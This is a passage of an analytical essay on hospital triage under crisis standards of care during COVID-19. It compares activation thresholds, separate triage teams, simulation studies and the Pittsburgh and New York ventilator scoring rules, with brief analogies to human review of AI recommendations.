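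James Zisfein, a doctor at a city hospital in the Bronx, had less support. He wrote to other bioethicists that staff had mostly stopped attempting resuscitation when there was no chance of survival, even without an order permitting them to withhold it. They had also withdrawn life-sustaining treatment, which Zisfein justified by citing the 2015 guidelines, although the state had not activated them. He described the withdrawals as arguably an "acknowledgment of reality, not a true triage". He may have been right if these patients were certain to die, but nobody independent of the staff had the job of confirming that they were.

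Powell and Chuang (2020), in *COVID in NYC*, concluded that the city's hospitals, despite an unprecedented expansion, still had shortages that called for formal crisis standards. That October, 15 of the city's intensive care directors discussed the surge with outside experts for four hours. The group concluded, according to ASPR TRACIE's webinar *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* (2020), that a crisis needs a clear declaration specifying which resources it covers, but that plans must also explain how to proceed if no declaration comes. It also concluded that triage decisions cannot wait for a cumbersome committee. Vikramjit Mukherjee, who directs an intensive care unit at Bellevue Hospital, recalled in Relias Media's *Experts Revisit Processes Surrounding Crisis Standards of Care* that some of the directors had seen staff apply crisis standards subjectively at the bedside.

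### Shortages in Minnesota and Oregon

In May 2020, Minnesota's officials, unlike New York's, published COVID-19 guidance on allocating ventilators. It was to take effect when the authorities triggered crisis standards for ventilators. *Minnesota Hospitals' Plans for Implementing Statewide Guidance* (Riggan, Kesler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the authorities never triggered them, although some hospitals had acute shortages at times in 2020 and 2021.

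All 14 Minnesota hospitals that responded to a survey between July and September 2020 had a triage plan or were writing one. Eight had held at least one training session for their triage teams, and five more were arranging training. The survey shows that a hospital could have a plan and a trained team and still be waiting for the state to act. It covered intentions, so it doesn't show how doctors allocated treatment when the shortages came.

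In Oregon, hospitals did not know which rules to follow. *Oregon Health Authority punts question of how to ration care* (Templeton, 2021) reported that the state revoked its triage guidelines in September 2020 because they might discriminate, and replaced them with general principles. A year later, when the delta variant filled the hospitals, a man in Roseburg who needed intensive care died in an emergency department while waiting for a bed. The chief physician of a hospital system in Bend said, "We are rationing care." Ethicists and doctors from several of the state's largest health systems wrote to the head of the health authority to ask what the rationing rules were, but received no reply.

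The authority's chief medical officer maintained that hospitals did not need a state directive to impose crisis standards. That would have removed the obstacle Ellis Hospital faced. But a hospital administrator on the Oregon coast found that the state's principles had "more don'ts than dos", which left hospitals with little help in deciding how to triage.

### Alaska's activation in 2021

Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage, the state's largest hospital, independently activated crisis standards on 11 September 2021 and began using a triage team, its chief medical officer, Michael Bernstein, told Tracy in *'Crisis standards of care' help hospitals address volume of COVID-19 cases*. Ten days later, a state order set up a crisis standards committee and directed hospitals to activate crisis standards either independently or together with the state, according to the Network for Public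 Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022). The state activated its own plan in early October, when crisis standards were in force at 20 facilities. Tracy also names Idaho among the states where hospitals adopted crisis standards or something similar.

Anchorage's isolation made it easy to show that transfers could not solve the problem. Most outside help was 1,500 miles away in Seattle, and hospitals in that region had their own surge. The three main Anchorage hospitals were already directing patients to one another when they filled up. Providence had postponed some operations, and the state was paying to bring in nurses and other staff.

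The Press Democrat's *In Alaska's COVID crisis, doctors must decide who lives and who dies* describes one night at Providence when a single intensive care bed was about to open up. Several patients at the hospital needed it, and so did someone in a remote community who had to fly in for emergency surgery. Steven Floerchinger, a doctor with 30 years' experience, discussed the choice with colleagues. They gave the bed to an emergency room patient they thought was more likely to survive, and the person who had to wait died. In this account, the doctors at hand made the decision among themselves, but by the time the article appeared, Providence's doctors were consulting an ethicist and a triage team.

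Bernstein said that crisis standards did not necessarily affect every patient. The team's purpose was to help when several people needed the same limited resource. He gave the example of three patients who needed round-the-clock dialysis when the hospital had only two machines. He gave no figures for how many cases the team had decided or how quickly. The Alaska case is therefore good evidence that a hospital can start a triage team without waiting for a state declaration, but we can learn little from it about how well the team worked.

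### Rationing that nobody records

Hick, Hanfling and colleagues found no American hospital that had been forced into open, planned triage of ventilators, though they wrote before Alaska's activation. But doctors told them in confidence about many cases of hidden triage, in which a doctor decided not to offer a ventilator to someone who would have received one in normal times. ASPR TRACIE calls it implicit triage when a doctor restricts normal treatment as inappropriate to the situation without explaining this to the patient and family. For example, a doctor might decide not to put an elderly patient on a ventilator and tell the family that it "wouldn't help" when nobody knows whether it would.

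The family then has no reason to appeal, because they believe they have heard a medical opinion. A later reviewer may find nothing in the notes about a shortage. The doctor may also be wrong about the shortage. In one case that Hick, Hanfling and colleagues describe, a doctor facing a decision about ventilation did not know that the state had just delivered several ventilators to the hospital. Someone told the doctor in time.

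Hidden triage can also distort the evidence that doctors use. Early reports suggested that a very high proportion of older COVID-19 patients on ventilators died, so some doctors withheld ventilation. Later data showed lower death rates, especially for people in their sixties. The review suggests that some of the early deaths may have resulted from doctors withholding treatment, which would have made withholding it from later patients look more reasonable.

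Nobody knows how common this was. The review gives examples from confidential accounts but no count, and doctors have reasons to conceal such decisions and to see them as ordinary medical judgement. Some evidence comes from complaints. In 2020 Disability Rights Oregon, the state's independent watchdog for disabled people, substantiated reports that hospitals had denied disabled patients ventilators or pressed them to sign do-not-resuscitate orders. Templeton reports that the hospitals still had plenty of ventilators at the time, so those denials cannot be blamed on a late declaration. They suggest that patients need protection from biased decisions before a crisis as well as during one.

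### How high to set the threshold

The case for a high threshold is that triage rules let doctors refuse treatment they would normally give. If a hospital starts using them too early, some patients may die even though the expected shortage never arrives. New York's alarming forecasts in March 2020 led Ellis Hospital to prepare for rationing, but it turned out to have enough ventilators for everyone. A high threshold also keeps pressure on hospitals and governments to find more beds. Hick, Hanfling and colleagues report that some places declared a crisis before making full use of transfers that could have relieved their hospitals. None of those places ended up performing open triage.

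But doctors keep making hard choices while they wait for a declaration, alone and often with poor information about supplies. Officials also have a motive to delay the declaration. Strosberg quotes the bioethicist Matthew Wynia, who co-wrote the National Academy of Medicine review, as saying that nobody wants to be accountable for tragic decisions, so "they roll downhill" from powerful people to the doctor at the bedside.

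Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the procedure. Starting the scoring rule too early risks denying care needlessly. Giving doctors someone to call and recording what they decide carries much less risk, and can begin well before the hospital reaches its limit. If a hospital has to start everything at once, it must delay this support until rationing begins.

### ASPR TRACIE's three levels

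ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Annex*, a template for hospitals to adapt, matches the amount of consultation to the likely harm rather than using a single trigger. Its preface says that in the worst surges, hospitals struggled to decide when to call a triage team. They did not know, for instance, whether to consult it about rationing dialysis or only about removing life support. Many clinicians therefore made allocation decisions without clinical or institutional support. Review of AI recommendations could be scaled to likely harm in the same way.

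| Likely consequence | Examples | Required consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Low: staff direct resources to the patients who will benefit most | Keeping the most capable ventilators for patients with complex needs; changing admission and discharge criteria | None, unless the choice falls outside the doctor's usual practice |
| Moderate: staff ration or share treatment, delay it significantly, or give it on a ward that does not normally provide it | Shortening or delaying dialysis; rationing drugs; caring for a critically ill patient outside intensive care | Consultation, and a report to the hospital's incident command |
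| High: staff cannot offer beneficial treatment or must withdraw it, and death or serious harm is highly likely | Allocating scarce ventilators, intensive care beds or machines that oxygenate blood outside the body | A triage team with several members, for withdrawing treatment or for direct competition between patients |

When a doctor faces a problem that the hospital's guidance does not cover, they call the intensive care director and the chief medical officer on duty, who decide together and then inform the incident commander, the person running the hospital's emergency response. The hospital also writes and circulates guidance for that treatment so that the next doctor with the same problem can use it. If the decision involves withdrawing life support that would normally continue, the chief medical officer appoints a triage team, which can meet online at any hour and includes clinicians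 who are not treating the patient.

The template has a separate safeguard against implicit triage. Staff should still start treatment unless it is clear that the patient will almost certainly die. A doctor who wants to withhold treatment must consult an experienced colleague, unless such judgements are part of the doctor's normal work, as when a neurosurgeon assesses a catastrophic head injury. The rules are looser just after a disaster with many casualties, when it may take an hour or two to learn how many patients there are. Doctors then decide using the information they have, preferably with the agreement of a colleague with similar training. If they abandon an operation because the patient cannot survive or others need the resources more, they record that colleague's name.

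Hospitals still have to meet conditions before using the template. The shortage must be continuing or likely to recur, attempts to obtain supplies or transfer patients must have failed, and other hospitals in the region must be facing the same problem. The state health department must know about the shortage but does not have to declare a crisis. To withdraw life support, however, a hospital must coordinate with the state, partly to secure legal protection for its staff. The most dangerous decisions could therefore still have to wait for officials, as they did in New York.

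The boundary between the upper levels is also unclear. In one passage, a call to the two senior doctors is enough for any decision that does not involve withdrawing life support, but in another, competition between patients for a life-saving resource goes to the triage team. The last bed in Anchorage would fit both descriptions, because nobody was going to lose treatment already under way but several people needed the same bed. A hospital adopting the template should settle this in advance, because doctors may face it in the middle of the night.

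Hick, Hanfling, Wynia and Eric Toner, who wrote the National Academy of Medicine review, also contributed to the template or reviewed it, so neither document independently supports the other. The template is also a plan, not a record of what happened when a hospital used it. It removes much of the confusion about when to ask for help, but a doctor still has to recognise that a decision is unusual enough to need it. Hick, Hanfling and colleagues found that doctors in the pandemic rarely thought their own improvised decisions were serious enough for a triage team, even when those decisions were outside their normal practice. A doctor who believes that a ventilator would be futile may not consult anyone, because that doctor doesn't see the decision as one about allocation.

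## Triage decisions made by someone other than the treating doctor

Most of the state procedures that Ennis and colleagues reviewed separate the triage officer from the treating doctor. The treating doctor still examines the patient and gives whatever care is available, while the triage officer compares that patient with everyone else who needs a ventilator.

The University of Pittsburgh policy gives three reasons for the separation: more objective decisions, no conflict of duties, and less distress for the treating doctor. A triage officer who has never met the patients has less reason to favour one of them. A treating doctor is supposed to argue for her own patient, and she can't do that properly while also weighing another patient's claim. She may also find it easier to keep caring for a dying patient, and to face the family, if someone else refused the ventilator.

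### The triage officer's job

At a hospital using the Pittsburgh policy, the heads of the departments that care for critically ill patients nominate the triage officers, which spreads the burden among departments. The chief medical officer and the person in charge of emergency management approve the nominations. Most officers would be intensive care or emergency doctors with a reputation for leadership and for handling conflict. The list has to be long enough that one is always available at short notice. Each day is divided into two shifts of at most 13 hours, with half an hour of overlap at each end for handover.

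The team's supporting nurse needs experience of acute care but may have left clinical work. The administrator gathers data and records each patient's priority and the location of every ventilator and bed. All team members train in applying the allocation rule, talking to families and clinicians about triage, avoiding bias against marginalised groups, and respecting the rights of disabled people. Ideally, the officer has also practised in a disaster drill.

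*Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, a December 2020 review, covers several articles that recommended a team so that triage decisions would not rest on one person. Small hospitals may struggle to staff one. An emergency doctor in Washington State pointed out that the region had one ethicist, and that the clinicians who might join a team were all working full time. Assigning an experienced doctor to a 13-hour shift as triage officer also takes that doctor away from treating patients when the hospital is probably short of staff.

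The Pittsburgh policy forbids triage officers to add their own principles to the allocation rule. They may not consider a patient's quality of life, or a disability that does not affect near-term survival.

The treating doctor learns of the triage officer's decision before the patient and family do. The two then agree on who will tell them. The treating doctor may prefer to do it alone, because the news follows naturally from a conversation about how ill the patient is. If they go together, the treating doctor explains the patient's condition, and the officer explains the triage decision and makes clear that the treating doctor did not make it.

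Banner Health's *Tertiary Triage Officers (TTO) Description of Duties* (2020), written for hospitals in Arizona, separates the decision further from the patient. Each hospital has a triage officer who tracks beds, ventilators and scores but does not make the triage decision. When the hospital has no other option, the officer telephones a central team. A typical question would be which of two patients, with scores of 3 and 8, should get the last ventilator. The officer must not reveal either patient's name, age, sex, race, religion, disability or insurance status. The central team must follow the scoring criteria exactly.

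This arrangement reveals some of the information it is meant to hide. If two patients have the same score, the officer reports whether either is under 18 or pregnant, so facts about age and sex can settle the decision. The standard note for patients' records could also easily mislead someone reviewing the case months later. In the Banner system a high score means low priority, but the note attributes a decision to treat to the patient's "higher Triage Priority Score".

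### The Washington State simulation

The Pittsburgh and Banner documents are plans, so they don't show whether a team of strangers can judge patients quickly and well from a few facts. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022) tested this in Washington State between December 2020 and February 2021 in *Functionality of Scarce Healthcare Resource Triage Teams During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They ran 12 sessions by video and analysed 11, with 37 participants. They dropped one session because its team had mistaken a list of example cases for strict definitions. Each team had at least two experienced doctors or nurses and one person with a background in clinical ethics.

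The patients were real and had been in intensive care at a Seattle hospital in 2020. The hospital had enough capacity then, so their survival should not have depended on rationing. For each patient, a researcher chose a random day of the stay and filled in a short form with what the records showed by then. The form listed the patient's age, severe chronic illnesses, reason for admission, time in hospital, severity of any lung failure, and whether the patient was getting better or worse. It left out race, ethnicity and sex. The teams also did not see SOFA scores, which Washington had already removed from its triage procedure.

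The teams first judged whether the patient was likely to leave hospital alive if given all the treatment they needed. They then put the patient in one of four colour-coded categories according to the chance of survival. A fifth, striped category was for a few conditions with an especially poor outlook, such as severe burns or a persistent coma.

In a 90-minute session, the teams reviewed a median of 23 patients and spent a median of 102 seconds on each. The middle half of the times fell between 50 and 268 seconds, so about a quarter of the cases took roughly four and a half minutes or more.

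The 102 seconds covers only the time a team spent discussing a particular patient. It excludes general discussion of the process and filling in the form, which the researcher had done beforehand. The teams were only making a prediction, and nobody had to inform a doctor or a family afterwards, or move a ventilator. A real triage decision would take longer.

The teams' yes-or-no predictions matched the patient's outcome in a median of 71 per cent of cases. They predicted death for 55.5 per cent of the patients who died (the sensitivity) and survival for 80.3 per cent of those who lived (the specificity). About a third of their predictions of death were wrong, and in a real shortage such a mistake could deprive someone of a ventilator.

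These figures imply that about 42 per cent of the judgements concerned patients who died. A team that predicted survival for everyone would have been right about 58 per cent of the time, so 71 per cent is a modest improvement.

Butler and colleagues also measured whether different teams put the same patient in the same category. Teams will sometimes agree by luck, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this:

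kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The weighted kappa for all 11 teams was 0.53, conventionally called moderate agreement, so a patient's category depended partly on which team assigned it. Kappa is 0 when teams agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If two teams agreed on 70 per cent of patients when chance would give 40 per cent, they would be 30 points above chance out of a possible 60, and kappa would be 0.5. The weighted version treats a disagreement between neighbouring categories as less serious than one between distant categories.

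After eight sessions, the researchers changed the procedure. The teams had felt confident about patients who were very likely to live or die, but not about those in between. The researchers therefore narrowed the top and bottom categories and widened the middle two. They also defined the striped category more precisely and explained where the form had come from and how a hospital would carry out the decisions. Because teams often compared a patient with earlier ones, the researchers supplied model cases for each category.

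| | First phase (8 teams) | Second phase (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival for the top category | Over 75% | 90% or more |
| Chance of survival for the bottom category | Under 25% | 10% or less |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions (median) | 68% | 76% |
| Weighted kappa between teams | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Patients who survived, from top category to bottom (medians) | 78%, 42%, 29%, 33% | 75%, 67%, 0%, 20% |

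Accuracy and agreement rose, but only three teams used the new procedure, and the researchers changed several things at once. The improvement could be due to the model cases, the wider middle categories or chance. In both phases the teams could pick out the patients with the best prospects, but patients they put in the bottom category survived slightly more often than those in the category above. In the first phase, half of the patients in the striped category survived. A hospital could rely on such a team to identify strong candidates for a ventilator, but would have much less reason to trust its ranking of the weakest.

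### Inside the sessions

For *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, the researchers watched all 12 sessions, which involved 41 people, and interviewed 21 of them afterwards. The interviews help explain the pattern of errors, since several participants said they chose the more hopeful category when they were unsure. One intensive care doctor would "rather overestimate someone's chance of survival than underestimate". This habit is humane, but if a team puts too many patients in the top category, the hospital needs another way to choose between them.

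The teams did not know how many beds or ventilators were available. One intensive care doctor was glad not to know, because knowing would have made it hard not to count the places left and wonder whether a younger patient might come later. Another was unsure and thought knowing might have helped. Hiding the number helps keep scarcity from biasing the team's predictions, since a team that knows only one ventilator is left may be more pessimistic about the second patient.

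Other planners, by contrast, wanted the people making triage decisions to know about the wider situation. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, an account of triage teams in San Diego County, lists awareness of conditions in both the hospital and the region among a triage officer's qualities. Banner's central team also knows how many ventilators are left, though not who the patients are.

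Keeping the supply hidden also made the work easier to bear. One doctor described the work as estimating a patient's chance of survival, which doctors do all the time, while someone else allocated the resources at "the next step". That doctor said the simulation had made it easier to imagine joining a real team. But if one group only predicts survival and another only counts machines, each can believe that the other made the decision.

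Participants disagreed about how useful the ethicist was. An intensive care doctor called the role "almost superfluous" during the session, because the people who designed the form had already settled most of the ethical questions. Others described ethicists helping. In one team, the ethicist asked whether a patient's age mattered, and the clinicians decided that the difference between 62 and 67 did not. Ethicists also reminded teams how they had classified similar patients earlier, and helped when two clinicians were stuck. One ethicist, who was also a nurse, felt useful only when the team was stuck on a case. An ethicist may therefore add little to easy cases but still be worth having to keep decisions consistent across a long session.

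The interviews only partly support the three reasons for separating triage from treatment. Some participants acted as advocates even though they did not know the patients, and caught themselves arguing for the best conceivable outcome in each case. Some teams moved pregnant patients up a category, although they were supposed to consider only survival. But one team said they would not want to live with the effects of a patient's stroke, then set this aside because the patient could survive.

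Participants agreed that a separate triage team would protect bedside doctors, but they expected the team's members to suffer. An ethicist compared the work to battlefield triage and called it "haunting". Using a separate team seems to move much of the distress from the doctors to the team's members, although they can share it and prepare for it.

A separate triage team does not always protect the treating staff from harm. *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic*, a paper from June 2020, describes how such a team could add to the harm, because staff whose patient dies after a decision they had no part in may have to cope with both the loss and being blamed for it.

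### Similar rankings for different reasons

In the Netherlands, national triage guidelines become legally binding if the health ministry declares a severe nationwide shortage of intensive care beds. In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, Abma, Olthuis and colleagues (2023) tested the guidelines in the spring of 2021 with 30 professionals in eight teams from four hospitals. Most were doctors, and nine were intensive care specialists. Each team ranked eight fictitious patients in the order they would get a bed, starting with the only one free. The sessions lasted 56 minutes on average, about seven minutes per patient, and the teams knew they had time for discussion.

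Teams follow a fixed series of steps under the guidelines. They exclude some patients, then compare the others' chances of survival, counting only differences of more than 20 per cent. Next, they compare expected lengths of stay. If patients are still tied, the team gives priority to some infected health workers, then to younger age groups, and finally draws lots.

Abma and colleagues describe the rankings as similar but the reasons as more varied. That fits the first set of patients well, since all four teams chose the same two people for the first two beds, but the rankings in the second set differed more. Two teams gave the first bed to a 22-year-old woman who had attempted suicide for the eighth time. A third team, after a long discussion, put her last among the patients it admitted, and the fourth refused her a bed on grounds that were not in the guidelines.

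Some teams expected a man with Down syndrome to take longer to come off the ventilator because he might find instructions hard to follow, and two of them gave him lower priority for this reason. The guidelines permitted length of stay as a criterion but also required equal treatment of disabled people, so a team could follow one part of them and break another.

Private opinions also influenced the estimates of patients' chances. Two intensive care specialists discussed two patients whose chances differed by about 10 per cent on paper. One patient was more willing to fight for recovery, and one of the specialists suggested that "by carefully considering the story you turn it into 20%", which would avoid drawing lots. Someone reading the record later would see a permitted medical reason and could not tell that the patient's attitude had produced the number.

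Other team members could prevent some of this. When someone mentioned that a patient had caught COVID-19 at an illegal party, or had young children, a colleague or the same speaker pointed out that it must not count. But the others rarely challenged the intensive care specialist on the most important question, the chance of survival, because none of them had the same experience. A team of four may therefore provide only one person's judgement on that question. One doctor wondered afterwards what a specialist at another hospital would have said.

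### Leaving the decision with the treating team

The Swiss, British, Belgian and German guides kept triage with the treating team, and Thailand's planners made a similar choice. *Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that Thai law gives decisions about prognosis and treatment to the treating doctor alone. A committee of five would only advise. The planners called it a patient review committee because "triage" could sound negative in Thailand. The first wave of infections subsided before the guideline came into force.

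The German approach tries to make triage objective by having several people decide together, rather than by keeping the decision away from the treating doctor. In *Decisions on the allocation of intensive care resources* (Marckmann, Neitzke and colleagues, 2020), eight medical societies recommend a "multiple-eyes principle". Two doctors with intensive care experience decide together, if possible with an experienced nurse, and bring in an ethicist or another specialist if necessary. Staff from both the emergency room and the intensive care unit should take part and try to reach a consensus. Under this system, a single doctor cannot quietly refuse a bed, but the people deciding may well be treating one of the patients concerned.

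Relying on a second doctor from the same ward has practical advantages. The staff are already there, they know the patient, and the family can question the people who made the decision. An independent triage team helps only if someone calls it, and according to ASPR TRACIE, American hospitals were unsure when to do so and found that the team's members did not always suit the problem.

Leaving triage to the treating doctors is a problem when patients under different doctors need the same ventilator. If the doctors decide together, the more senior or more persuasive one may get it for their own patient. The Washington and Dutch simulations don't show how often this would happen, because neither compared decisions by treating teams with decisions by separate ones.

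ASPR TRACIE's three levels combine the two designs, using a separate team only to decide whether to withdraw life support or which of several patients gets a machine they all need. The smallest such team consists of the chief medical officer, two intensive care clinicians who are not treating the patient, and an ethicist. Dividing the decisions this way seems best, because the separate team handles only those where a doctor's loyalty to one patient could harm another.

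The same test can apply to AI recommendations. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert for a patient in their care usually has no conflict of duties, so there is little reason to send the alert to someone not involved in the patient's care. But an engineer responsible for keeping a company's server running does have a conflict when a security program recommends disconnecting it, so someone else should probably make the final decision.

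### What distance from the bedside loses

Doctors in the Washington simulation missed being able to look at the patient. One intensive care doctor said a glance through the window could influence a prognosis, even when it was hard to say why. Another said the lack of information had left them feeling "pretty blind". Some patients' details didn't make sense together, and the teams could not call the ward to ask.

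Leaving a fact off the form keeps it from the triage team, but members may still make their own assumptions about it. An ethicist noticed that the team had immediately begun calling the first patient "he", although the form did not give the patient's sex.

More detail might not have improved the decisions. One doctor who wanted it also thought it could cause "decision paralysis" and introduce bias. An emergency doctor valued bedside colleagues' opinions because they knew the patient, but recognised that those opinions were biased too. The Pittsburgh policy makes some use of this knowledge by having triage teams consider the treating clinicians' views when they reassess patients on ventilators.

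Teams worked faster as a session went on and spent less time trying to imagine the person behind the form. An emergency doctor found the later discussions "clearer, but also colder". Another remarked that a computer could have done the work, and that behaving like one out of tiredness would defeat the purpose of using people. Similarly, however independent they are, someone who reviews AI recommendations from a remote centre and sees only the data the system used lacks the advantage of knowing something the system does not.

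Deciding from a distance also makes it harder to know what happens to the patient next. One doctor could accept that a patient would not get a ventilator, but only if assured that the patient would get palliative care. Without that assurance, the team would be "just passing out ventilators and feeling horrible about it".

A triage team that never meets the patient depends on information from someone who has seen the patient or read the records. An intensive care doctor in Washington wondered who would fill in the forms, and thought the public would need assurance that the person was competent and accurate. If the treating doctor supplies the information, the person reporting whether the patient is getting better or worse is also the patient's advocate. A separate team can apply the rule evenly to the facts it receives, but it may be unable to tell when one of them is wrong.

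## Scoring rules fixed before the emergency

A triage team applies a scoring rule that planners wrote before the shortage, when they had time to argue about it. The planners have already decided, for example, whether a nurse should come before a retired teacher, so a triage officer does not have to decide it while two families wait. The officer needs only to collect a few facts about each patient and add up the points.

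The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law also considered leaving the choice to the doctor at the bedside. It recognised that patients trust experienced doctors, but it expected doctors under extreme stress to treat similar patients differently, show biases they were unaware of, and worry about lawsuits. A rule should at least make decisions more consistent, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, raters agreed more closely when they used an algorithm to set priorities for intensive care than when doctors relied on their own judgement.

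A published rule also lets other people check a decision. Another doctor can recalculate a patient's score to see whether the triage officer followed the rule, whereas a family cannot test a doctor's statement that someone else was more likely to benefit. Recalculating the score doesn't show whether the rule picks the right patients, and planners had little evidence about that when COVID-19 arrived.

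### Three patients under the Pittsburgh policy

The University of Pittsburgh policy of April 2021 gives each patient a total, and the patients with the lowest totals have the highest priority.

| What the triage officer considers | Points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital: under 25% | 1 |
| Risk of dying in hospital: 25–49% | 2 |
| Risk of dying in hospital: 50–75% | 3 |
| Risk of dying in hospital: over 75% | 4 |
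| An end-stage illness likely to cause death within a year, even if the patient survives the current one | Add 4 |
| Essential work with a high risk of infection | Subtract 1 |
| Home in a very disadvantaged neighbourhood | Subtract 1 |

Essential workers have a point subtracted from their score because they accept a higher risk of infection on behalf of everyone else. The category includes shop assistants, farm workers, cleaners and bus drivers as well as hospital staff. The neighbourhood adjustment uses the Area Deprivation Index, which rates areas of about 1,500 people on a ten-point scale from 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and surroundings. An officer can look up the rating for a patient's home address in less than a minute, and a rating of 8 or more qualifies the patient for the adjustment. Pittsburgh's planners included the adjustment because poorer patients and patients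 of colour more often reach hospital with chronic illnesses that raise their predicted risk of death. They did not use race itself because of legal and political obstacles.

Suppose three patients need a ventilator on the same evening.

| Patient | Risk of dying in hospital | Adjustments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 68, retired accountant | 30% (2 points) | None | 2 |
| Ben, 41, supermarket cashier | 55% (3 points) | −1 for essential work | 2 |
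| Carla, 35, web designer with end-stage cancer | 20% (1 point) | +4 for the cancer, −1 for her neighbourhood | 4 |

Anna and Ben tie, and Carla comes last. The policy gives priority to the younger patient when their ages differ significantly, so Ben gets the first ventilator and Anna the second. If Anna and Ben had been about the same age, the officer would have drawn lots.

A hospital that wanted only to send as many people as possible home alive would reverse this order. It would treat Carla first, with her 80 per cent chance of leaving hospital, then Anna, with 70 per cent, and then Ben, with 45 per cent. Pittsburgh's planners accepted results like this because they wanted fair access as well as the most survivors, and because they thought an expected death within a year should count heavily against a patient. They ignored life expectancy beyond that year, so a patient likely to live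 three more years has the same claim as one likely to live 30. This protects people with disabilities that shorten life. Anyone who objects to the order can see which line of the table produced it.

### A total of minus 1

The policy gives the range of totals as 1 to 8, but its table allows lower ones. For example, a 50-year-old bus driver with a 15 per cent risk of death gets 1 point, then loses one for the job and one for living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, for a total of minus 1.

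The triage officer could keep the total of minus 1 or raise it to 1, the lowest total in the policy. Suppose a 25-year-old lawyer with the same risk and no adjustments also needs the ventilator. If the officer keeps the minus 1, the driver gets the ventilator. If the officer raises it to 1, they tie and the lawyer gets the ventilator because the lawyer is younger. Hospitals that sort patients into Pittsburgh's three colour groups have a similar gap, because the highest-priority group covers totals of 1 to 3 and nothing lower.

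Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had to settle the question when they programmed the Pittsburgh rule for the simulation in *Simulating crisis triage*. They allowed totals from minus 1 to 8. This fits the purpose of the adjustments better, because raising lower totals to 1 would cancel the adjustments for the patients most likely to survive. But an officer who raised a total to 1 could cite the stated range as justification.

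The age tiebreaker is also unclear. In one passage it applies to patients with similar totals, and in another only to those with identical totals. The policy never defines a significant age difference, and its only example compares a patient of 45 with one of 85. Walsh and colleagues used four age bands in their simulation, divided at 40, 60 and 75. Under those bands, a patient of 60 would get priority over a patient of 61 in a tie, which Pittsburgh's planners probably did not intend.

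Some of the vagueness is deliberate. After consulting disability experts, the policy's planners left out a list of illnesses likely to cause death within a year, because they feared doctors would apply it without assessing the individual. The largest item in the score, worth four points, so depends on a doctor's judgement. Two doctors could add up the points correctly and still give Carla totals of 0 and 4. Recalculating a score catches arithmetic mistakes but can't settle a disagreement about what the rule means. A hospital can settle many such questions beforehand by scoring invented patients and writing down its answers.

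### New York's exclusions and SOFA bands

New York's 2015 guidelines have fewer criteria. Doctors first exclude patients who are likely to die almost immediately even with full treatment. The grounds for exclusion are some cardiac arrests, very low blood pressure that does not respond to treatment, brain injuries that leave no response to pain, burns that at most 10 per cent of patients survive, and any other condition that is just as deadly.

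The triage officer then sorts the remaining patients by SOFA score, using bands adapted from the Ontario protocol. In the chart, patients who score below 7 or have only one failing organ go into the red group, which has the highest priority. Those who score 8 to 11 go into the yellow group. Patients above 11 join the excluded patients in the blue group, which gets ventilators only if there are some to spare. The chart omits a score of exactly 7, but a footnote elsewhere in the guidelines puts it in the red group.

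When several red patients need the same ventilator, the officer draws lots, except that a child takes priority over an adult. If Anna, Ben and Carla all had SOFA scores of 5, they would have equal chances. Carla's cancer would not count against her, because New York considers only whether she would survive the present illness. Ben's job would not help him either, because the Task Force doubted that a health worker who needed a ventilator would recover in time to return to work. It also found it hard to say who should qualify, since cleaners, morgue workers and unpaid carers take risks too. If all of them had priority, some communities might have no ventilators left for anyone else, including children.

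Pittsburgh's planners rejected exclusions altogether. They thought that a fixed list was too rigid when the number of free ventilators could change daily, and that excluded patients would conclude that their lives were "not worth saving". The practical difference is smaller than it appears, because an excluded patient in New York can still have a ventilator that nobody else needs.

Other states differ more. Ennis and colleagues found 32 state plans with usable triage steps, and 20 of them listed chronic illnesses. Eleven used the list to exclude patients, eight to lower their priority, and one only to break ties. Twenty-one plans considered how long a patient would live after leaving hospital, and those that gave a number set limits from six months to five years. Carla's chances would therefore depend heavily on which state she was in.

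The Task Force also decided that officers should not compare patients within the same colour group. One reason was that a SOFA score of 5 does not reliably indicate a lower risk of death than a score of 6. This is reasonable for those two scores, but the blue group contains patients whose prospects differ far more.

### When the wrong patients lose their ventilators

In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) applied New York's rule to a New York City hospital system's records from spring 2020. They started the simulated rationing when patients were using 250 ventilators, 95 per cent of the number the system had owned before the pandemic. The crisis lasted about 15 days and involved 674 patients. All had actually been on a ventilator, so the researchers knew who had survived with one. They assumed that anyone refused a ventilator or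 removed from one would die. Because the rule involves drawing lots, they ran the simulation 10,000 times and averaged the results.

In the average run, about 164 patients were denied a ventilator or lost one, and 44.4 per cent of them had survived in reality. Only 34.8 per cent of the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated ventilator survived. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06), so chance could explain it. But under a rule intended to save the most lives, the patients who receive ventilators should have a clearly higher survival rate than those who are denied or lose them. On average, reallocation took ventilators from about 71 people who would have lived and gave ventilators to about 53 people who survived.

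Only about ten of the 164 were refused a ventilator at the start. The others lost theirs after a time trial, when New York's rule compares a patient's new SOFA score with the previous one. A patient whose score is not improving can fall into the blue group even if the score is fairly low. After seven days on a ventilator, a patient with a steady score of 6 could be in the same group as one with a rising score of 14. If the hospital needed one ventilator from that group, it would draw lots between them.

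Nearly half of the patients who lost out had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had a moderate score, or a low one that was not improving. About 61 per cent of them actually survived. The rule treated slow progress as a sign of approaching death, but many COVID-19 patients recovered slowly. A patient who has already survived a week may also be more likely to live than a new arrival whose illness has not yet peaked.

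Missing tests made some new arrivals look healthier than they were. The researchers counted any missing part of a SOFA score as normal, as other studies have done and as a busy hospital probably would. Among patients placed in the red group when they were intubated, 31 per cent lacked at least three of the six parts. Only 20 per cent of those patients survived, about the same as in the blue group. A patient who arrived close to death could receive top priority because no laboratory results were back yet. A hospital could avoid this by giving such patients a provisional score until the results came back.

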